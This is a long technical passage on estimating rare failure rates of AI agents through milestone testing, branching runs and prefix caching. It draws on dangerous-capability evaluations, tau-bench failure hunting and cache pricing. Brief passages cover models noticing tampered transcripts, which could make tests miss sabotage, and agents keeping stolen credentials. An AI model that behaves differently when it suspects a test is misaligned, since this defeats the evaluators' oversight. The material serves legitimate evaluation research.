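### Certifying a low risk when every trial misses

If every trial fails, the product of the pass rates is zero, even though the true risk may not be. Phuong and colleagues therefore reported an upper limit. They treated every pass probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before testing, updated on the results, and reported the value that P had a 97.5% probability of being below. On the "Implement paper" task, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra failed all ten trials at each of four milestones, and the reported limit was just under 1 in 2,700. Reaching the same limit with full runs would take about 10,000 runs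 with no successes.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* gives a method for choosing the number of tests beforehand. In the simplest case, the task has four milestones that the agent goes through once, and the tester wants to show with 95% confidence that the chance of completing all four is at most 1 in 10,000.

Suppose the chance is really higher than that. The four pass probabilities then multiply to more than 1 in 10,000, so they cannot all be 0.1 or lower. With an equal number of tests at each milestone, a clean sheet is most likely when all four are only just above 0.1. Each test then misses about 90% of the time, and eight tests at each milestone all miss with probability 0.9^32, or 3.4%. That is below 5%, so 32 misses are enough. Seven tests at each milestone give 5.2%, which is just too high. (Twenty-nine tests would do if one milestone got eight and the others seven.)

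With full runs, the tester needs 29,956 runs without a success, the smallest N for which 0.9999^N is at most 5%. That is 936 times the number of short tests. The difference in compute is larger still, because most of the short tests start partway through the task. The 32 tests use as much compute as eight full runs if each stops at the end of its own quarter of the task, or 20 if each continues to the end.

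Branching cannot produce the 0.01% limit on P that prepared states give. If 32 runs start from the beginning and all miss the first milestone, the tester learns that the probability of passing that milestone is below about 9% and learns nothing about the other three, so the limit on P is also about 9%.

The comparison still overstates the advantage of the short tests, because a single pass voids the certificate. Take an agent whose pass probability is 5% at every milestone. Its P is 1 in 160,000, which is 16 times safer than required, yet it would fail all 32 short tests only 19% of the time, compared with 83% for all 29,956 full runs. So the 32 tests will usually be inconclusive unless the agent almost never passes a milestone. A tester who wants to allow a few passes needs different thresholds and more tests.

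The count also omits the cost of preparing the states, as *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* acknowledges. Four milestones need three prepared states, since the first trial starts from the beginning. With a limit as strict as 1 in 10,000 and one-dollar full runs, each prepared state would have to cost nearly $10,000 to cancel the saving, so preparation is unlikely to change the choice of method. At a limit of 1 in 100 it could, since 299 full runs are enough.

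### What a missed attempt erases

A deployed agent can usually attempt a task more than once, and may retry many times. How quickly the risk grows with repeated attempts depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* models the task as a chain in which the agent's position is the number of milestones it has passed. Each attempt is one try at the next milestone. A pass moves the agent up by one, and a miss sends it back to the last checkpoint, a point at which progress is safe. If there are no checkpoints, every miss sends the agent back to the beginning (full reset). If every milestone is a checkpoint, the agent loses only that attempt when it misses (full retention).

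For example, an agent might miss all ten attempts at each of four milestones in a test meant to show, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task is at most 1 in 100. If the pass probability is the same at every milestone, the highest value compatible with 40 misses is 0.088, because the chance of 40 misses is then 0.912^40, or about 2.5%.

- Under full reset, the agent needs four passes in a row. In B attempts there are B − 3 places where such a streak could start, and each succeeds with a probability of at most 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600. The total stays below 1 in 100 for up to 169 attempts.
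- Under full retention, the four passes can come at any point. Ten attempts contain 210 different sets of four, and the chance of at least four passes is 0.8%. With eleven attempts it is 1.2%, so the record covers only ten.

The figure of 169 is slightly conservative because it leaves out the attempts used in streaks that end after one or two passes. A computer-assisted proof in the same paper extends it to 185.

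The gap between the two rules widens quickly with more tests or more milestones, as the paper's other cases show.

| Milestones | Misses at each | Limit on the risk | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, full retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 1 in 100 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 1 in 100 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 222,455 | 31 |
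| 4 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 19 | 6 |

Doubling the number of tests multiplies the attempts covered by about 14 under full reset and by about two under full retention. By the paper's formula, certifying a risk of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence over 100 attempts takes 96 tests under full reset and 1,332 under full retention. For a million attempts at 97.5% confidence, the paper's figures are about 1,200 tests under full reset and about 16 million under full retention.

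Full reset fits an agent that begins each attempt in a fresh sandbox with no memory. It doesn't fit most of the capabilities that worry evaluators, because an agent that has rented a server or stolen a password still has it after failing the next step. For these capabilities, the lower figure is safer to use.

### Dividing the tests among milestones

Dividing the tests unevenly among the milestones weakens the certificate. Suppose the tester splits the 32 tests from the one-pass example as 17, 5, 5 and 5. An agent just over the limit could then fail all 32 tests up to 5.6% of the time, if its pass probabilities are higher at the milestones with few tests. With eight tests at each milestone, it would do so at most 3.4% of the time.

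When an agent gets many attempts, some milestones stop mattering. Suppose a chain has four milestones, each with a 1% pass probability, and a checkpoint separates the first three from the last. With 10,000 attempts at each part, the agent has only about a 1% chance of ever passing the first three in a row, but if it reached the last milestone, it would almost certainly pass it. Testing the last milestone is therefore of almost no use, because even a low pass probability there would barely reduce the agent's chance of success.

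*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* proves the general rule for very rare risks. The most efficient plan divides the tests equally among the milestones in groups that the agent is unlikely to complete within its attempts, and gives almost none to groups that it is nearly certain to complete. Groups in between get fewer tests per milestone, about half as many in one worked case. The rule is exact only in the limit, except under full retention, where an equal division is best for any number of attempts. Elsewhere the error can be tiny, as in an example with two milestones and three attempts, where the best division is 48.65% to 51.35%. The rule also assumes that every test takes the same resources, but tests with long tool calls take more.

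### Whether prepared states stand in for real ones

All of these certificates assume that a deployed agent is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was in the tests, whatever has happened earlier in the run. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* calls this the transport assumption and says that the tests do not check it. The true risk can exceed the certified limit if the prepared states are harder than the ones the agent reaches by itself, while easier prepared states only make the certificate cautious.

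The assumption has to hold after every history, not just on average. Suppose an agent finds a good approach in one run out of 20 and then passes all four milestones, and otherwise passes none. It completes the task in 5% of runs. But if every test draws a new approach, the agent passes each milestone 5% of the time, and multiplying the four pass rates gives 1 in 160,000. The agent would also fail all 32 tests 19% of the time, and so get a certificate for 1 in 10,000. If a tester allows for any such dependence between milestones, a 2020 bound by Bishop and Povyakalo on testing the components of a system applies. Under that bound, 32 failed tests support a limit of only about 9%, no better than 32 full runs.

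A coding agent's success rate can depend heavily on its starting state. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) started five recent models from work that another agent had submitted as complete although it still failed some hidden tests. The models saw the original request and the files, but no transcript. Compared with a clean start, their success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower on DeepSWE, a set of tasks in code repositories, and 20.6 to 34.9 points lower on command-line tasks.

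The drop occurred even though the inherited work was nearly finished, with the median DeepSWE state already passing 98.4% of the hidden tests. In most of the failed runs, the agent submitted the work with exactly the same tests failing, although it could pass most of those tests when it started from scratch. Li and colleagues chose these states because they contained hidden faults, whereas a prepared milestone state should be correct, so the drop won't be the same size in milestone tests. Still, a state closer to the goal may not be easier to continue from.

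A model may also notice that it did not write the transcript it is continuing. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models continue a transcript of seriously harmful actions and then answer whether the earlier turns were their own. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 88% of the tampered transcripts. Because the question came after the continuation, this result does not show that noticing changed the model's behavior. If it did, the tests would miss failures more often than real runs do. This matters more when testing for failures that depend on a model's inclinations, such as sabotage, than when testing whether it can complete a task.

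A tester can check part of the assumption at the early milestones, where some of the agent's own runs get through. The tester starts half the trials from states those runs reached and half from prepared states, then compares the pass rates. This comparison isn't possible at milestones that no run has reached, which are the ones that required prepared states in the first place.

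## Branching customer-service and search agents: the saving from shared beginnings alone

A tester can also copy an agent's runs at ordinary points, whether or not the runs have moved closer to the failure. Copying then saves compute only because the copies don't repeat the beginning they share (the prefix). Some systems that search for failures in customer-service conversations work roughly like this, and so do some that train agents. Their published figures show how much compute a shared prefix saves, and a formula from survey statistics gives the maximum saving when estimating a failure rate.

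### Hunting for failures in customer-service conversations

The benchmark tau-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. One language model plays a customer with a goal, such as cancelling a flight. The agent under test has to follow company policy while it reads and changes a database, and a program checks the outcome. The usual practice is to run every task several times from the start. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, compare this with a branching system from IBM called DIVERT, which works as follows:

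1. Run a few complete conversations per task and save a snapshot before every customer turn. The snapshot holds the transcript, the database, the random seed and the internal state of the agent and the simulated customer.
2. Take one of the conversations, in rotation, and have a language model read it to the end. The model picks the customer turn where a different reply would change the agent's behaviour most.
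3. Have a model write three other replies that keep the customer's goal, and choose the one least similar in meaning to the original.
4. Restore the snapshot, insert the new reply and continue to the end. The result joins the pool and can be branched again.

In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants to cancel a flight but has no proof of insurance. In the original conversation, the agent passes the case on and does not cancel the flight. DIVERT goes back to the turn where the proof was missing and has the customer supply a confirmation number. The agent then cancels the flight, although the airline's record shows no insurance.

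The table gives results for the 50 airline tasks, with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B as the agent. Agent tokens are the tokens the agent writes.

| Conversations per task | Agent tokens | Failures found per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 full runs | 388,000 | 15.0 | 37 |
| 2 full runs and 2 branches | 658,000 | 18.4 | 40 |
| 2 full runs and 8 branches | 1.4 million | 19.7 | 44 |
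| 8 full runs | 1.5 million | 14.7 | 41 |

For about the same number of tokens, two runs with eight branches found a third more failures than eight full runs, and found them in three more tasks. That is a useful improvement for someone looking for bugs to fix, but it is smaller with some agents. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same tasks, four branches raised the number of failures found per 100,000 tokens only from 12.7 to 13.9.

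Most of the improvement comes from generating fewer tokens per conversation. The first row implies about 58 failures in 100 conversations and the second about 121 in 200, so the failure rate barely changed (58% against 61%). The average number of agent tokens generated per conversation fell from 3,880 to 3,290 because a branch doesn't regenerate its prefix. That reduction alone would raise failures per token by 18%, compared with the 23% reported.

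Nakash and colleagues also added the parts of DIVERT one at a time, averaging over all three companies with 12 conversations per task. Twelve full runs yielded 13.6 failures per 100,000 tokens. Eight full runs plus four branches from chosen turns, with ordinary customer replies, yielded 15.1. New replies raised this to 15.8, and choosing the least similar reply raised it to 16.2. Restarting partway supplied more than half of the total gain, but on its own it reduced the number of tasks with a failure from 78 to 75, presumably because there were eight independent starts instead of twelve.

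These counts leave out the text that the agent reads. Branches share 35% (airline) to 58% (telecom) of their tokens with other conversations, word for word from the beginning, compared with under 1% for independent runs. A server with a prefix cache could skip rereading that text, but Nakash and colleagues did not measure this saving.

### Why failures found per token is not precision

Finding more failures per token doesn't mean getting a better estimate of the failure rate. DIVERT is not designed to estimate that rate, and there are three reasons its branches can't simply be averaged to get it.

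P averages over customers' replies in the proportions in which customers usually give them, but DIVERT favours unusual replies. A language-model judge found that the new replies strayed from the customer's goal slightly less often than the originals (25% against 28%), but a reply can fit the goal and still be one that hardly any customer would write. Importance sampling could use weights to correct for the bias towards unusual replies. The tester would need the probability of each new reply under both the ordinary simulator and DIVERT's procedure, and the second is hard to calculate when a program picks the least similar of three replies.

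Even with ordinary replies, the choice of turn biases the estimate, because the model that picks the turn has read how the conversation ended. Suppose a run consists of two tosses of a fair coin and fails if both come up heads, so the true failure rate P is 1/4. The model reads each finished run and restarts it after the first toss if that toss was heads, and from the beginning otherwise. Half of the copies then fail with probability 1/2 and half with probability 1/4, which gives an average failure rate of 3/8. Restarting every run after the first toss would give the correct 1/4.

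The third problem is that copies of one run resemble each other. In an extreme case, the prefix uses half of the run's compute and completely decides the outcome. Continuing every prefix five times uses as much compute as three full runs and produces five outcomes, so the tester finds two-thirds more failures per token. But the five outcomes are identical, so the tester learns no more than from one run while using three times the compute. The gain, as defined for naive Monte Carlo, is 1/3.

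At around 60%, the failures in these tests are also too common for branching to help much in estimating their rate.

### Tree rollouts in agent training

Training systems also copy runs. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task several times, and the update makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. The best-known algorithm of this kind is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Generating the attempts takes most of the training time, so developers want more attempts for the same compute.

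*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces Tree-GRPO, a system that trains agents to answer questions with a search engine. For each question, it generates a few full runs, picks random steps within them (never the final answer), and continues from each of those steps to a new answer, so several answers share the same beginning.

A branch from a random step takes half as much compute as a full run on average. In a run of T steps, the branch can start after any step from 1 to T − 1, which leaves between T − 1 steps and 1 step to do, or T/2 on average. One full run with two branches therefore uses as much compute as two full runs but yields three answers, which explains the paper's figure of about 1.5 times as many runs for the same budget.

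With six branches per full run, the system gets 7 runs for the steps of 4, a ratio of 1.75. The ratio stays below 2 however many branches the system adds, because each branch takes half as many steps as a full run. Counting tokens read instead of steps lowers the ratio. Without a cache, a branch from a random point reads about two-thirds as many tokens as a full run, so the ratio for two branches per full run drops from 1.5 to about 1.3.

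The trained agents improved more than the figure of 1.5 might suggest, but the extra runs explain only part of the improvement. With a budget of four full runs per question, ordinary GRPO reached 31.8% accuracy on questions that need several searches, and Tree-GRPO reached 36.8%. When Ji and colleagues kept the branching but compared all the runs as one group, as GRPO does, accuracy was 33.8%. The other three points came from also comparing branches of the same tree, which helps identify the steps that made the difference.

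The later paper *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports token reductions of roughly 16% to 38% for training with trees. Its agents trained on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. When a run reaches a state that an earlier successful run also passed through, and is about to take a different action, the system copies the run, gives the copy the successful run's action and lets it continue.

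The 16% to 38% reduction is in the total tokens each method used up to the training step where its success rate peaked, not in the tokens used per run. It therefore also depends on how fast the agent learns and on when a noisy test score is highest. The version with the 38% reduction peaked at 81.9% success, while the full method, which used 16% fewer tokens than GRPO, peaked at 93.8%.

In the same experiments, Tree-GRPO used 24% to 41% more tokens than plain GRPO, although it shares prefixes. Zhao and colleagues conclude that sharing prefixes can't explain their savings, and credit the choice of where to branch. In their formula for the saving from sharing, the prefix takes c0 compute and each continuation takes c1, so K separate runs take K(c0 + c1), while K continuations of one prefix take c0 + K·c1. Sharing therefore saves (K − 1)c0. As K grows, the fraction of compute saved rises toward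 c0/(c0 + c1), which is the prefix's share of a run.

### The same variance, cancelled or kept

A shared prefix also affects the variance, in opposite directions for training and estimation. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse the training case in *Branching Policy Optimization*. Their system, BPO, generates one full run per task and saves the sandbox at the steps where the model was least certain what to do next. It starts several continuations from each saved state, then scores each one against the average of the others from the same state.

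The analysis splits the variance of a run's outcome into two parts. A share b comes from differences between prefixes, since some leave the agent in a better position than others. The rest comes from what happens after the prefix. When a training system compares two continuations of the same prefix, the prefix's contribution cancels out. He et al. prove that the variance of the comparison is 1 − b times what it would be with independent runs. In their experiments, the size of BPO's training updates had 0.42 to 0.58 times the variance of GRPO's.

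A tester who estimates a failure rate takes the average of the continuations, not the difference between them. The prefix's contribution then stays in, and no number of extra copies reduces it. With K continuations per prefix, the variance of their average is the variance of a single run multiplied by

b + (1 − b)/K.

BPO therefore works best when b is large, which is when branching without selection is worst for estimation. Branching later makes b larger, which helps BPO further. For a tester, branching later means each copy takes less compute, but the copies are more alike.

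BPO's measured ratios would imply that b is about one half if the variance of outcomes behaved like the variance of training updates. This is a rough guide at best, and b can be much smaller for rare failures.

### The best number of copies

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in each village. Another interview in the same village saves travel, but neighbours tend to give similar answers. *SIPO* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on the theory of this kind of survey, known as cluster sampling, to analyse shared prefixes.

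The tester generates independent prefixes at a cost of c0 each and continues every one of them K times, at c1 per continuation. Multiplying variance by cost, and leaving out the variance of a single run, which is the same for both methods, gives

(b + (1 − b)/K) × (c0 + K·c1).

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that don't depend on K, then K·b·c1, which grows with K, and (1 − b)c0/K, which shrinks. The sum is smallest where these last two are equal, so the best number of copies is

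K = √( c0(1 − b) / (c1·b) ).

At that K, the product is (√(b·c0) + √((1 − b)c1))². Naive Monte Carlo corresponds to K = 1, where the product is c0 + c1, so the gain is

(c0 + c1) / (√(b·c0) + √((1 − b)c1))².

If the prefix takes half the compute of a run and b is 0.1, the best K is 3 and the gain is 1.25. If b is 0.5, the best K is 1, so the tester should not branch. The table uses the best whole number of copies, shown in brackets, and assumes that forking takes no compute.

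| Share of variance from the prefix (b) | Prefix is 20% of cost | Prefix is 50% of cost | Prefix is 80% of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards 0 | 1.25 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 1.14 (5) | 1.67 (10) | 3.50 (20) |
| 0.1 | 1.01 (2) | 1.25 (3) | 2.00 (6) |
| 0.3 | 1 (1) | 1.03 (2) | 1.34 (3) |
| 0.5 | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1.11 (2) |
| 0.8 | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |

By the formula, branching helps only if the prefix accounts for a smaller share of the variance than of the compute. The condition is a bit stricter in practice because the number of continuations must be a whole number. If the prefix and a continuation use equal compute, two continuations per prefix are more efficient than one only if the prefix's share of the variance, b, is below a third.

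The top row shows the maximum gain, (c0 + c1)/c1. A gain of 2 means the same precision with half the compute. Sharing a prefix can save at most the prefix's share of the compute, and it saves that much only if the prefix has no influence on the outcome. Any compute used for forking adds to c1 and lowers the maximum gain.

The maximum saving can be large. If an agent spends 80% of each run installing software in much the same way, copying it after the installation could reduce the compute needed for testing to close to a fifth. But unlike in multilevel splitting, the saving doesn't grow as the failure gets rarer, because c0 and c1 don't depend on P.

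### Choosing which runs to copy

The database example shows how much of the gain comes from choosing which runs to continue. It has levels at steps 10 and 20, pass rates of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.10, and an overall probability P of 0.005.

If only some prefixes can lead to the failure, and each of those does so with probability w, then b = (w − P)/(1 − P). At step 10, w is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025 and b is 0.02. At step 20, w is 0.1 and b is about 0.095. Correlation between copies is therefore mild, which favors plain sharing. The table compares five ways of copying, leaving out the overhead of forking.

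| What the tester copies | Gain |
|---|---|
| Every run at step 10, five copies each | 1.26 |
| Every run at step 20, four copies each | 1.55 |
| Every run at both steps, two copies and then three | 1.60 |
| At step 10, only runs with the password, 18 copies each | 4.1 |
| Runs with the password, then runs that have logged in (the original design) | 5.6 |

The first and fourth rows use the same saved states and differ only in which runs the tester copies. In the first row, 80% of the copies start from runs that never found the password and can't fail. In the fourth, those runs each finish once, and all the extra compute goes to runs that can still delete the database. The gain is three times as large as in the first row, even counting the compute used to finish the other runs. In the fifth row, the tester chooses again at the login which runs to copy.

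In a result about training, Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent replaces its usual action with one taken in the same state by a run that succeeded, its chance of success rises on average by the variance of success across actions divided by the mean. If all actions are equally good, the rise is zero. The same algebra applies to prefixes and failures. The prefixes of failed runs have an average failure probability that exceeds the overall probability P by Var(v)/P, where v is the chance of failing from a given prefix. At step 20 in the database example, that average is 0.1, while P is 0.005. Differences between prefixes therefore help a tester who can choose which runs to copy, but they add variance when the tester copies every run equally.

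### Reusing a run that was chosen for its result

The same calculation shows that choosing which runs to copy by their results biases the estimate. Suppose a tester waits until the runs have finished, goes back to step 20 in the ones that deleted the database, and continues each of them several times. About 10% of the copies would fail, which is 20 times too high as an estimate of P. Branching avoids this bias by choosing runs based on what they did before the copying point, and by multiplying the copies' failure rate by the share of runs that reached that point. A progress score that uses only the transcript so far doesn't introduce this bias, even if it predicts the failure badly.

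A subtler version arises when the tester counts the original run alongside its copies. Fu and colleagues study it in training systems that branch where the output is surprising, meaning that the model gave the text a low probability. The system goes back to the state before a surprising continuation and generates new ones. Only the original was selected for being surprising. If surprising output tends to go with worse results, the original will on average score lower than the new ones, although they all have the same prefix.

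The SIPO paper tests for this bias by comparing the chosen original continuation with new ones from the same state, using the difference between two new continuations as a control. Early in training, the average difference between two new continuations was close to zero, while the chosen original differed from the new ones. SIPO corrects the original's value with a model in which the bias depends on the original's rank among the candidates and the strength of the correlation between surprise and results.

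The correction is approximate because it treats the candidates as independent, although many share prefixes. In question-answering tests with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the correction and two changes to how the system chooses and makes branches together raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points over the closest competing method.

A tester who wants a failure rate doesn't need such a correction, because they can run new continuations. If the decision to copy used only what happened before the copying point, the original's ending can be counted like any copy's, which saves the compute of one continuation. If the decision used anything later, such as how surprising the next action was or how the run ended, the tester should count only the new endings. Even these can still be biased, as in the coin example, if the choice of copying point depended on how the run ended.

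## Coding agents on an inference server that caches prefixes

When a tester forks a coding agent's run at step 30, the fork starts with a transcript that may already hold tens of thousands of tokens. The model has to process that transcript before it can write step 31. This takes very little compute if the server still has the cached results from the original run. Otherwise, the model has to process the whole transcript again, which adds to the compute the fork uses.

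### Reading, writing and stored prefixes

A language model handles each request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes many input tokens in parallel. For each token, it computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. In the second phase, called decode, it generates its answer one token at a time, using the keys and values of all the tokens before it.

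The model keeps nothing between requests, so the agent's software resends the whole transcript at every step. A prefix cache lets the server avoid reprocessing most of it. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the tokens before it, so two requests have identical keys and values up to the first token where they differ. The server stores these after each request and reuses them for any later request that begins with the same tokens. If the tester changes one word in the instructions at the top, the server has to recompute everything from that word on.

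vLLM and SGLang are two open-source programs for running language models on one's own machines, and both can cache prefixes. SGLang, as Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HiState*, describe it, arranges the keys and values in a radix tree, which stores a shared beginning once and splits where two texts diverge. The copies of an agent's run form a tree of the same shape, so the structure suits branching well.

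Both programs reuse a cached prefix only up to its last complete block of tokens. On Pan and colleagues' test server, a modified vLLM, a block holds 576 tokens. A 60,000-token transcript fills 104 blocks, so the server recomputes only the last 96 tokens.

The same server has room for 2,560 blocks, or about 1.5 million tokens, which is enough for at most 18 transcripts of 80,000 tokens each. When the memory is full, servers usually delete (evict) the least recently used entries. Some set-ups first move them to ordinary memory or disk, from which the server can load them back. Commercial providers instead sell a minimum cache lifetime of minutes or hours.

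### A run of 40 steps

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps, each step adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript, and the provider charges a tenth of the normal input price for text it finds in the cache. Step k then reads 2,000 new tokens at full price and 2,000(k − 1) old ones at a tenth. Over the run that makes 80,000 new tokens and 1.56 million cached ones, so the input costs as much as

80,000 + 0.1 × 1,560,000 = 236,000 full-price tokens.

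Without a cache it would cost 1.64 million, seven times as much.

The last ten steps account for 89,000 of the run's 236,000 token-equivalents, or 38%, although they are only a quarter of the steps, so a copy made at step 30 uses more compute than its step count suggests. The copy's first request reads a 60,000-token prefix, which counts as 6,000 tokens if it is in the cache. The original run would use the same 6,000 at step 31, so forking adds no model compute when the prefix is cached. On a miss, the prefix counts as the full 60,000 tokens, a quarter of a whole run, and the copy's total rises from 89,000 to 143,000.

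Branching avoids repeating the first 30 steps, including the text the model wrote, the commands the agent ran and the input for both. The cache avoids rereading earlier steps, and naive Monte Carlo gets that saving too, because each naive run reuses its own earlier steps. A fair comparison is therefore 89,000 for the copy against 236,000 for a full run with the cache, a ratio of 2.7. Against a full run without a cache the ratio is 18, but most of that saving comes from the cache.

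### Measured workloads

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) records how 43 developers used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, between September 2025 and June 2026. It covers about 4,300 sessions, 357,000 model requests and 433,000 tool calls. The models read 54.9 billion tokens and wrote 187 million, or about 290 read for each one written. The servers found 95.7% of the input in their caches.

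In the median request, the model read 119,000 cached tokens and 875 new ones, and wrote 214. The transcript grew by an average of about 1,700 to 1,800 tokens per step, so the example's 2,000 is realistic. At list prices, cached reads made up 59.5% of the total cost, new input 29.2% and output 11.2%. Cached reads were two-thirds of input spending, as in the 40-step run.

The models had to process the remaining 4.3% of the input in full. Only 19% of that text was new. The models had processed the rest before, but the servers had since deleted it from the cache. The models therefore processed 5.3 times as many tokens in full as they would have with a perfect cache. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of 3.8 times.) Most of the avoidable reprocessing followed a pause by the user. The cache hit rate was 97.5% after a tool call but 84.4% after a message from a person.

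An unattended test has no such pauses, so 97.5% is the better guide for naive runs. The data come from the researchers' own daily work, and other teams may use their agents differently.

API prices are a poor guide to the work done on a server. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with two open-weight models, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, on two Nvidia H100 chips under vLLM. They used five sets of tasks, including software repair, data analysis and web research. The cache supplied 84.6% to 99.5% of the input, a share similar to TraceLab's, but decode took 91.0% to 98.6% of the model's time and prefill took the rest.

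Cached reads make up most of the bill because the provider charges for every cached token at every step. When testers run their own server, the keys and values are already in the chip's memory, and the server does little with them beyond reading them during decode.

Reading took at most 9% of the model time that Yuan and colleagues measured, so a better cache can save no more than that. Branching saves more because a copy doesn't write the earlier steps again. Model time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens written, so a copy made at step 30 of 40 takes about a quarter of a run's model time, not 38%. It takes somewhat more if long transcripts slow the model down. In the TraceLab data, Codex's median speed, including the wait for the first token, was about 43 tokens per second on transcripts of 12,000 to 23,000 tokens and 29 on transcripts of about 185,000.

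The second consequence is that a single cache miss adds little time. In one test, prefill took an average of 2.2 seconds when the cache supplied only 17% of the input, and 0.5 seconds when it supplied 99%. Requests averaged about 11.5 seconds with a working cache, so 40 of them would take nearly eight minutes, and an extra two seconds at the start of each copy would add well under 1%.

The situation is different when every request misses the cache. Yuan and colleagues ran few enough agents in their main tests that the cache evicted nothing, then increased the number on a server running Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

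| Agents at once | Input found in cache | Tokens written per second, per request | Average prefill time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.9% | 30.1 | 0.5 s |
| 20 | 16.8% | 17.0 | 2.2 s |
| 25 | 19.2% | 10.3 | 3.5 s |

Increasing the number of agents from 15 to 20 made the cache almost useless, because their transcripts no longer fit in memory and kept evicting one another. Prefill still took under 10% of the request time, but the extra prefill slowed text generation for every other request on the server. With 25 agents, each request ran at a third of its speed with 15, so the server probably produced less text overall.

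A tester who starts hundreds of trials at once can easily reach this limit. But copies of one run use less cache than separate runs, because the server can store their shared beginning once. Five copies made at step 30 of the 40-step run take up 160,000 tokens of cache by the time they finish, compared with 400,000 for five separate runs.

### Current prices and lifetimes

Until recently, the standard price for cached reads was a tenth of the input price, and it still applies to many models. Both Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had this price in the June 2026 price list that Zhu and colleagues used. Anthropic's documentation, *Prompt caching*, now lists a twentieth for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.1.

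Anthropic also charges for writing to the cache, at 1.25 times the input price for a lifetime of five minutes or twice the input price for an hour. A cache miss can therefore cost more than reading the text without a cache. The table gives the cost of the 40-step run at four sets of prices, in full-price input tokens. The last three rows assume the five-minute lifetime.

| Prices | Whole run | Share of the last 10 steps | Prefix at step 30, hit | Prefix at step 30, miss |
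|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads at 1/10, no charge for writing | 236,000 | 38% | 6,000 | 60,000 (25% of a run) |
| Most other Claude models, reads at 1/10 | 256,000 | 37% | 6,000 | 75,000 (29%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reads at 1/20 | 178,000 | 33% | 3,000 | 75,000 (42%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1, reads at 1/40 | 139,000 | 30% | 1,500 | 75,000 (54%) |

Cheaper cache reads make late copies cheaper relative to a full run, which helps branching. They also make a cache miss relatively more expensive, because a full run costs less while rereading the prefix costs the same. At Fable 5.1's prices, rereading the prefix after a miss at step 30 costs more than half as much as all the input for a full run.

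These figures exclude output tokens. At TraceLab's average of about 520 output tokens per step and Opus 5.5's rate of $20 per million, output adds $0.42 to the run's $0.71 input cost. The $0.30 cache miss at step 30 is 27% of the total cost, compared with 42% of the input cost alone.

OpenAI's terms are more convenient for branching. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price to write to the cache with a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes, and 2.5 times for 12 hours. Microsoft's cloud, which also sells OpenAI's models, usually clears an ordinary cache after five to ten idle minutes and always within an hour, according to Microsoft's *Prompt caching*. Its extended option keeps entries for up to 24 hours by moving them to storage attached to the chips.

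Zhu and colleagues found the same limits by observing requests from outside the server. In both Claude Code and Codex, requests with low hit rates began to appear after five idle minutes, and after an hour almost every request missed. They also calculated that keeping prefixes for one minute could give a hit rate of 85.4%, while five minutes would give about 94% and an hour 98.6%. Keeping them for an hour would require nearly seven times as much storage for waiting sessions as keeping them for one minute.

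### Prefixes that wait for the end of a stage

Fixed-effort branching can leave cached prefixes idle long enough to expire, because each stage has to finish before the next one starts. In the database example, the runs that find the password at step 10 wait while the others continue to step 30. At TraceLab's average of 28 seconds per step, they wait about nine minutes, which is longer than Anthropic's default cache lifetime but shorter than OpenAI's.

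A tester can avoid the miss by using the prefix before it expires, since each use restarts its lifetime for only the price of the read. Anthropic accepts requests for zero output tokens, which load a prompt into the cache or refresh it without writing an answer. At Opus 5.5's prices, refreshing the 60,000-token prefix costs 3,000 tokens each time and losing it costs an extra 72,000, so 24 refreshes cost as much as one miss. Sent just under every five minutes, they would keep the prefix cached for nearly two hours.

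Paying for the one-hour lifetime from the start is less efficient than refreshing. It adds 45,000 tokens by step 30, and the tester pays this on every run, including the many that never reach the level, whereas the tester pays for refreshing only on the runs to be copied.

Fixed splitting avoids the wait, so the copies can start while their shared prefix is still in the cache. Even when a single machine runs the copies one after another, the waiting copies lose little of the benefit of caching, at least with ordinary attention models on one's own server. The running copy uses the prefix's keys and values at every step, so the prefix never becomes the least recently used entry.

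The theory of equal stages leaves out this advantage of fixed splitting. The advantage seems too small to outweigh the risk of choosing the wrong splitting factor, since refreshing the prefixes solves most of the problem for fixed effort with modest extra compute.

If the prefix has expired, the cost depends heavily on the order in which the copies start, because a cache entry becomes available at Anthropic only once the first response has begun. Five copies started together from an expired 60,000-token prefix would all miss the cache and be billed as 375,000 tokens in total, more than the cost of two whole runs at Opus 5.5's prices. If the tester starts one copy and waits for its response to begin before starting the other four, the total is 87,000.

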